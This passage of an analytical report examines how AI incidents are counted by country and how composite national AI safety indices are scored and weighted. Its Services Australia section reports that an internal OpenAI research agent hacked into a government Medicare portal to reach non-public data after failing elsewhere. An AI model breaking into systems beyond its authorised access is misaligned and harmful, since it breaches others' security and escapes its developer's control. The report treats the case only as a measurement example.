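The monitor's country label makes it more convenient than the AI Incident Database for national comparisons, but "where it occurred" has no clear meaning for a chatbot with users everywhere. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) describes an outage that affected users worldwide, including in the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. The summary probably mentions those three countries because the selected articles did. According to the entry, the outage caused no harm under the OECD's definition. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude an outage unless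 it had serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care.

Automatic dating can also fail. The OECD entry *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) is from 11 May, but its computer-written summary gives 11 June as the date of the failure. At least one date is probably wrong, and the error would put the event in the wrong month.

Duplicates are a bigger problem for national counts. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A case that leads to an inquiry, a trial and a verdict could therefore appear in the monitor several times. Countries whose newspapers follow a story for months would get more duplicates.

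The OECD doesn't give an error rate for the country labels. Manually checking a few hundred entries in several languages would show whether the labels are reliable enough for national totals.

### Why the totals are rising

Stanford HAI's AI Index, which takes its incident counts mainly from the AI Incident Database, reports 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month. At that average rate, it would record about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database.

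A rise in recorded incidents can have at least three causes, as an invented example shows. In the first year, a country's AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events and the press reports a fifth of them. Any one of three changes would then raise the count by half:

| | Uses of AI | Harmful events per million uses | Share reported | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 20% | 200 |
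| People use AI more | 150 million | 10 | 20% | 300 |
| The press reports more | 100 million | 10 | 30% | 300 |
| AI causes harm more often | 100 million | 15 | 20% | 300 |

The count alone can't distinguish the last three rows. In the third row, the country is no more dangerous than before.

The real rise probably has more than one cause. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes it to wider deployment and to more cases entering the public record. The share of surveyed organisations that use AI rose from 78 per cent in 2024 to 88 per cent in the next edition of the AI Index, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). That increase is much smaller than 55 per cent, but organisations that already used AI may now use it for many more tasks.

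A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey gives some evidence that doesn't depend on press reports. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 per cent. The average per organisation may still not have risen, because the remaining share, which presumably includes those with more than five, fell from 28 to 21 per cent. The survey left out China, and organisations may not know about harm to the public, such as deepfake scams.

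The totals also depend on how much time the editors have to record cases. They keep adding cases from earlier years, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that past figures change as a result. A fair comparison between years would use each year's count as it stood the same number of months after that year ended. The OECD has used its current method since November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events, so growth in its series across that date may partly reflect the change of software.

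### The Services Australia case

A 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows how much incident counts by country depend on the rules for assigning places and dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, apparently didn't notice. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public, and staff found the message the next day. They confirmed the weakness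 on 15 September and took the portal offline.

Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reported on 24 September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had made the breach public. His office and Australia's AI Safety Institute had learned of it on 19 September.

The case could go into a national count in several ways:

| Rule | Result |
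|---|---|
| Country of the harmed organisation | Australia |
| Country of the developer | United States |
| Full credit for every country involved | Australia and United States |
| Month of the event | June |
| Month the developer recorded it | August |
| Month the government learned of it | September |
| Month of the first public report | September |

An Australian minister who wants to know how often AI harms Australians needs incidents counted by where the harm occurred, while someone studying whether American companies control their agents needs them counted by the company's country. Incidents can also be counted in full for both countries, as whole counting does for internationally coauthored papers. This suits separate national reports but not a combined total, which would count some incidents twice.

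The choice of month also determines which quarter the case is counted in. A second-quarter report published in July would have missed it, because nobody had yet recorded the breach. If the compiler dates incidents by when they happened, the second-quarter figure has to be revised later. Dating them by publication avoids revisions but counts a June failure in September.

The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page lists the breach as one incident, dated 18 June, with the agency as the harmed party. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese gave the same date. The government documents date it 19 June, probably because it was still the 18th in California. A one-day difference at the end of a month would put the event in two different months. The OECD's software works from recent news, so it would most likely assign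 the case to September. The government released the documents on 23 November, long after the four-day limit, so articles about them could create a second entry.

How much harm the agent did is also debatable. The portal held aggregated statistics, not patient records, as Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles stressed in BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The agent also visited three other government websites, but only to read public information it was allowed to see. Services Australia rated the impact as low. The AI Incident Database's threshold is broad enough to include such a case, while a stricter compiler could call it a hazard.

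If OpenAI hadn't searched its own logs, the breach might never have been counted. Other developers may have had similar failures that they haven't looked for.

### Official reporting duties

Laws that require companies to report incidents could bring cases like this to light. The main ones in Europe and the United States apply only to severe events:

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Start |
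|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
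| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

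The European rule for high-risk systems, which covers AI used in areas such as recruitment and medical devices, is the most promising source of national counts. Companies must report an incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred, so each country could count its cases by the same rule. However, few reports are likely before December 2027, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules.

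The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in 2025 and California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report mainly to the EU's AI Office, so their reports would produce a European total rather than national ones. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed, without naming companies. That summary could become one of the first official totals, but it will cover only rare events, and the harm may have happened outside California. The same event could also appear in European, Californian and New York figures, so adding them together could count it more than once.

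The Services Australia breach would probably not have met California's threshold, because it injured nobody and the agent bypassed a government website's controls rather than its developer's. Even if New York's law had been in force and covered the case, it would have required OpenAI to report the breach to New York by mid-August, but not to Australia. A country that wants to count harm to its own residents needs its own reporting requirement or an agreement to receive reports from abroad.

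China's approach covers less severe events. In September 2025 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published a practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. AI Safety in China describes its three types of incident:

- Content incidents involve harmful or illegal information, including a model that explains hacking techniques.
- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
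- Cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overloading a service until it stops working.

The guide also sets four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. A mass leak of sensitive personal data is at the second-highest level, and large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is at the highest. Under the guide, which isn't a law, companies are supposed to notify regulators of significant incidents.

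A count based on the Chinese guide would be hard to compare with a Californian one. It could include chatbot answers that broke China's rules on political content, which California doesn't ask about, and the guide omits loss of control, which is on California's list. A larger Chinese total might therefore mean only that China counts more kinds of event.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) published its own framework, the AI Incident Response System, in January 2026. J-AISI says the framework assumes that incidents will happen despite precautions, and advises organisations throughout the AI supply chain on limiting the damage. The framework is guidance, so no company has to report anything under it.

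No government appears to have published a national total of AI incidents by the end of November 2026. The nearest equivalents each cover a single sector. For example, since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the data.

A government that starts a national count could avoid much of the confusion by recording the developer's country and the harmed party's country separately, along with the dates of the event, its discovery and its disclosure. Readers could then apply whichever counting rule suited their question. Publishing the number of rejected reports and the reasons for rejection would also help, because a stricter reviewer can lower the total even if the number of accidents stays the same.

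## Ranking countries by a single AI safety score

A country can publish many safety papers but have few laws and no safety institute, so separate counts don't show whether it is ahead of another country overall. A composite index combines such indicators into one score by putting them on a common scale, weighting them and adding up the results. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, leads the team behind two such indices. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa publishes a third, which covers more countries but treats safety as one part of responsible AI.

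### What the indices measure

Zeng's team released its first AGILE Index of AI governance, covering 14 countries, in February 2024. The latest edition appears to be *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which scores 40 countries on 43 indicators. Only three deal clearly with safety: the number of recorded AI incidents, participation in international agreements such as the Bletchley Declaration, and the number of papers on AI safety and security. The other indicators range from supercomputers to public trust in AI.

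The team's *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), published that February, applies the same framework to safety alone. It also covers 40 countries and has six pillars:

- The governance environment combines cybersecurity with recorded AI incidents.
- National institutions include safety institutes and similar networks.
- Governance instruments are laws and technical or policy frameworks on AI safety.
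- Research covers safety papers and patents.
- International participation is based on ten declarations, meetings and commitments.
- Existential safety concerns plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

The South African centre starts with a questionnaire. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), researchers in 135 countries looked for laws, policies and government projects dated between November 2023 and September 2025. They had to support each answer with a public source, and several layers of reviewers checked the results. "Safety and Security" is one of 17 policy topics. The index groups it under "Trust and Safety", along with redress for people harmed by AI, impact assessments, and AI-facilitated misinformation and violence. Existing datasets supply figures on related conditions such as cybersecurity and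 consumer protection.

### Scaling and weighting

Papers and incidents come in different units, so they need a common scale. The basic AGILE formula is:

score = 50 + 25 × (country's figure − average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely countries are spread around the average. A country one standard deviation above the average scores 75, and a country two or more above it scores 100. For a figure such as the number of papers, Zeng and colleagues score both the total and the number per resident, then average the two scores. On most policy indicators, a country scores 100 if it has the policy and 0 if it doesn't.

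In the Global Index on Responsible AI, a country can earn up to 22 points on each policy topic, and Adeleke and colleagues convert the points to a score out of 100. Unlike a score from the AGILE formula, this part of a country's score doesn't depend on how other countries perform.

The AGILE team then takes plain averages at each level. It averages indicators into 17 dimensions, dimensions into four pillars, and pillars into the total. This sounds neutral, but an indicator with few neighbours counts for much more than one in a crowded group. Adeleke and colleagues give 60 per cent of the weight to government policy, 30 per cent to existing conditions and 10 per cent to the work of civil society organisations. The following shares can be calculated from the structure of the two indices:

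| Indicator | Index | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded AI incidents | AGILE | 12.5% |
| Participation in international AI governance | AGILE | 1.8% |
| AI safety and security papers | AGILE | 1.7% |
| Safety and security policy | Responsible AI | 3% |
| Low-carbon share of electricity | Responsible AI | 3% |
| Cybersecurity | Responsible AI | 1.2% |

The AGILE Index gives incidents more than seven times as much weight as safety papers, because incidents are one of only two dimensions in their pillar. The Global Index on Responsible AI gives a country's use of low-carbon electricity the same weight as its policy on AI safety and security. It's hard to see why a reader interested in safety would choose either set of weights.

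Adeleke and colleagues explain how they chose their pillar weights. For the first edition, the core team members each divided 100 points among the pillars, and the new weights keep roughly the same balance. They consider government action the main driver of responsible AI, and they gave civil society a low weight partly because the data on it are less comparable. The *Global Index for AI Safety* gives weights within its existential safety pillar, but its methodology table doesn't list weights for the six pillars themselves.

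An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Country P is strong in research, and country L in laws and institutions. The largest producer in the index publishes 10,000 safety papers, so the compiler gives one point per 100 papers.

| | Safety papers | Research score | Laws and institutions score | Total, equal weights | Total, research 30% and laws 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country P | 9,000 | 90 | 40 | 65 | 55 |
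| Country L | 3,000 | 30 | 80 | 55 | 65 |

Country P leads by ten points with equal weights. The two countries tie when research counts for 40 per cent of the score, and P trails by ten points when research counts for 30 per cent.

Scaling can also reverse the order. Suppose a new country with 20,000 papers joins the index, so that one point requires 200 papers. P's research score falls to 45 and L's to 15. With equal weights, P has 42.5 points and L has 47.5, although neither country has changed. The AGILE formula works differently, but its scores also depend on which countries are included, and the index grew from 14 countries to 40 in one edition.

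### Who leads and who trails

The *Global Index for AI Safety* puts the United States first with 76.0 points out of 100, followed by Britain with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Belgium (17.1) and Peru (15.8) are last. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, Norway is first and Italy second, while Chad and Afghanistan are 133rd and 134th. The differences for individual countries are large:

| Country | Rank for AI safety (of 40) | Rank for responsible AI (of 135) |
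|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 7 |
| China | 3 | 42 |
| South Korea | 4 | 37 |
| Singapore | 6 | 40 |
| Italy | 14 | 2 |
| Norway | 28 | 1 |
| Belgium | 39 | 16 |

Norway and the United States change places because the two indices measure different things, not because the second ranking includes more countries. Research, safety institutes and attendance at summits raise the United States' score in Zeng's index, while the other index gives higher scores to countries that regulate AI across many subjects, including labour rights and public procurement.

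The safety ranking depends heavily on national institutions. The index lists nine countries with such an institution, and eight of them hold the top eight places. The list gives each institution's name and date but not its staff or budget, so China's network, which has no staff of its own, appears alongside Britain's institute of about 200 people.

The ninth country is Argentina, which ranks 13th even though it took part in none of the ten international initiatives. Its institution is an "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security", and the government web page the index cites is about new tools against cybercrime, so the unit seems to use AI for police work, not to make AI safer. If the six pillars count equally, a full score for having an institution would be worth almost 17 of Argentina's 27.9 points, and without them it would rank last.

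In the 2025 AGILE Index, China overtook the United States for first place. Germany also scored above 60, while India and South Africa were among the countries that scored low on all four pillars. Chinese public bodies fund the index, which may make some readers suspicious of the result, but the same team had ranked China third for safety five months earlier.

A better reason for caution is that a small change in score can change the order. Zeng and colleagues attribute the United States' fall mainly to the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, which left the country drafting new legislation. A country scores 100 for a general AI law in force and 50 for a published draft. This indicator makes up one-third of one of the seven dimensions in its pillar, so losing 50 points on it lowers the total by only about 0.6 points. Either the two countries were almost level or something else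 contributed. The scoring rules in the same report also still list the United States as an example of a country that gets 100 points, so it's unclear which score the team used.

### Policies and their effects

It is much easier to find out whether a policy exists than whether it works. All 40 countries in the AGILE Index have a national AI strategy, so the indicator for having one gives each of them 100 points and can't affect the ranking. The index's "governance effectiveness" pillar includes public attitudes to AI, the share of women among researchers and the number of open models. None of these measures whether a law has prevented harm. High public trust in AI could mean that people haven't heard about its failures.

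Adeleke and colleagues also give points for what governments do to carry out their policies. On each topic, a binding law earns 12 of the 22 points for its type alone, and a non-binding policy or strategy earns 10 or 11. Up to three government projects add two points each. But provisions for putting a policy into practice, such as a responsible body, a budget and monitoring, together add at most one point. A government could therefore gain more points by running a single workshop than by funding a regulator to enforce the law.

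*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), the main report on the results, found evidence of implementation for only 55 per cent of the policies in force. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, while 28 had independent oversight bodies. These counts are more informative than the average score of 35 out of 100, because a reader can see what is missing. Adams and colleagues also mostly use such counts, because the scores depend on many choices that readers may not notice.

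European countries also benefit from sharing laws. EU regulations, including the AI Act, count as binding rules on ten topics for each of the 21 member states in the index. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that these regulations explain much of the members' strong performance. They assess implementation separately in each country, which limits the effect, but a member still gets most of the points for a law before doing anything to enforce it. The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so members are getting points for protection that people don't yet have.

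Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that their index doesn't directly measure whether policies achieve their aims or how AI affects people. In his introduction to the *Global Index for AI Safety*, Zeng argues that the index is meant to help countries recognise their deficiencies, not to sort them into "paragons or laggards". The separate pillar scores are reasonable for that purpose, but an overall ranking to one decimal place encourages the comparison he wants to avoid, especially since only 12 points separate the bottom 28 countries.

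### Missing evidence

Missing data can look like a lack of activity. For the existential safety pillar, Zeng's team relied partly on grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave to six AI companies, four of them American, one British and one Chinese. France's Mistral wasn't among them, so France has no company grade, just like a country with no AI developers. The team found no government plans for existential risk in any of the 40 countries.

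When a numerical figure is missing, Zeng and colleagues try to avoid counting it as zero by estimating it from the previous year's figure or the country's other scores. One of their main sources on public opinion is a survey of 32 countries, so at least eight of the 40 have no results from it. The method assumes that a country does about as well in areas with missing data as in those that were measured. This is usually fairer than a zero, but it can hide a weakness.

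The Global Index on Responsible AI replaces missing figures from outside datasets with averages for countries of similar income in the same region. But when a researcher finds no policy on a topic, the country gets none of the 16 points for policies, even if the government has a policy it hasn't published. The country can still earn up to six points for government projects.

Secrecy can even raise a country's score. Adeleke and colleagues reduce a country's total by 4 to 10 per cent if researchers find evidence that its government has used AI unacceptably, such as for social scoring. They found such cases in 35 countries, including Germany and Canada but not Turkmenistan or Afghanistan. Adams and colleagues admit that open countries may look worse because their abuses are easier to find, but argue that the variety of countries on the list shows the evidence can be collected. They hope the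 indicator will encourage more reporting.

Language and choice of website create other gaps. The AGILE Index measures public discussion of AI with Google Trends, although China blocks Google's search engine. It finds papers by searching titles in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for keywords, which works poorly for research published only in Chinese or Spanish. Incident counts instead disadvantage countries that get more coverage in English-language news, because the index lowers a country's score for the extra incidents this coverage brings to light. The index combines several sources to reduce such errors, but this helps less when the sources have the same bias.

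Using researchers who read local documents is a better solution. The questionnaire and the reviewers' messages were in English, but the evidence could be in any national language. This method costs more and limits which countries can take part, because the centre included only those where it could find suitable researchers.

### Tests of robustness

A robustness test recalculates a ranking with other reasonable methods to measure how much it changes. Neither of Zeng's indices describes one in its methodology. Adeleke and colleagues compared 47 versions of their ranking, using different scales, weights and ways of combining scores. Among the versions most similar to their own, about a third of countries moved by no more than five places, and about a third moved by more than ten.

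They publish a range for each country, after removing its highest and lowest ranks:

| Country | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| Singapore | 40 | 38–51 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |

Norway's lead is solid, and the United States stays ahead of China throughout these ranges. But Singapore's two-place lead over China is not a sound basis for any conclusion.

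The ranges also leave out the change that affects the ranking most, replacing the ordinary average with a geometric one. A geometric average penalises uneven results, so a high score in one area makes up less for a low score in another. Adeleke and colleagues exclude it because many countries still have zeros in such a new field. That is defensible for recording early progress, but less so for measuring safety, where a good training programme may not make up for the lack of any body that can stop a dangerous system.

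They also replaced their estimates for missing data with zeros, which moved Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda by ten or more places but made little difference to most countries. When they removed one indicator at a time, removing low-carbon electricity changed the ranking the most.

Adeleke and colleagues call the test independent, but Daniela Benavente, a co-author, also gave the project methodological support and reviewed its statistics. An outside team could repeat the work, since the centre makes its country data freely available. For Zeng's indices, even a table of results under three or four sets of weights would help readers see which countries' positions depend on the team's choices.
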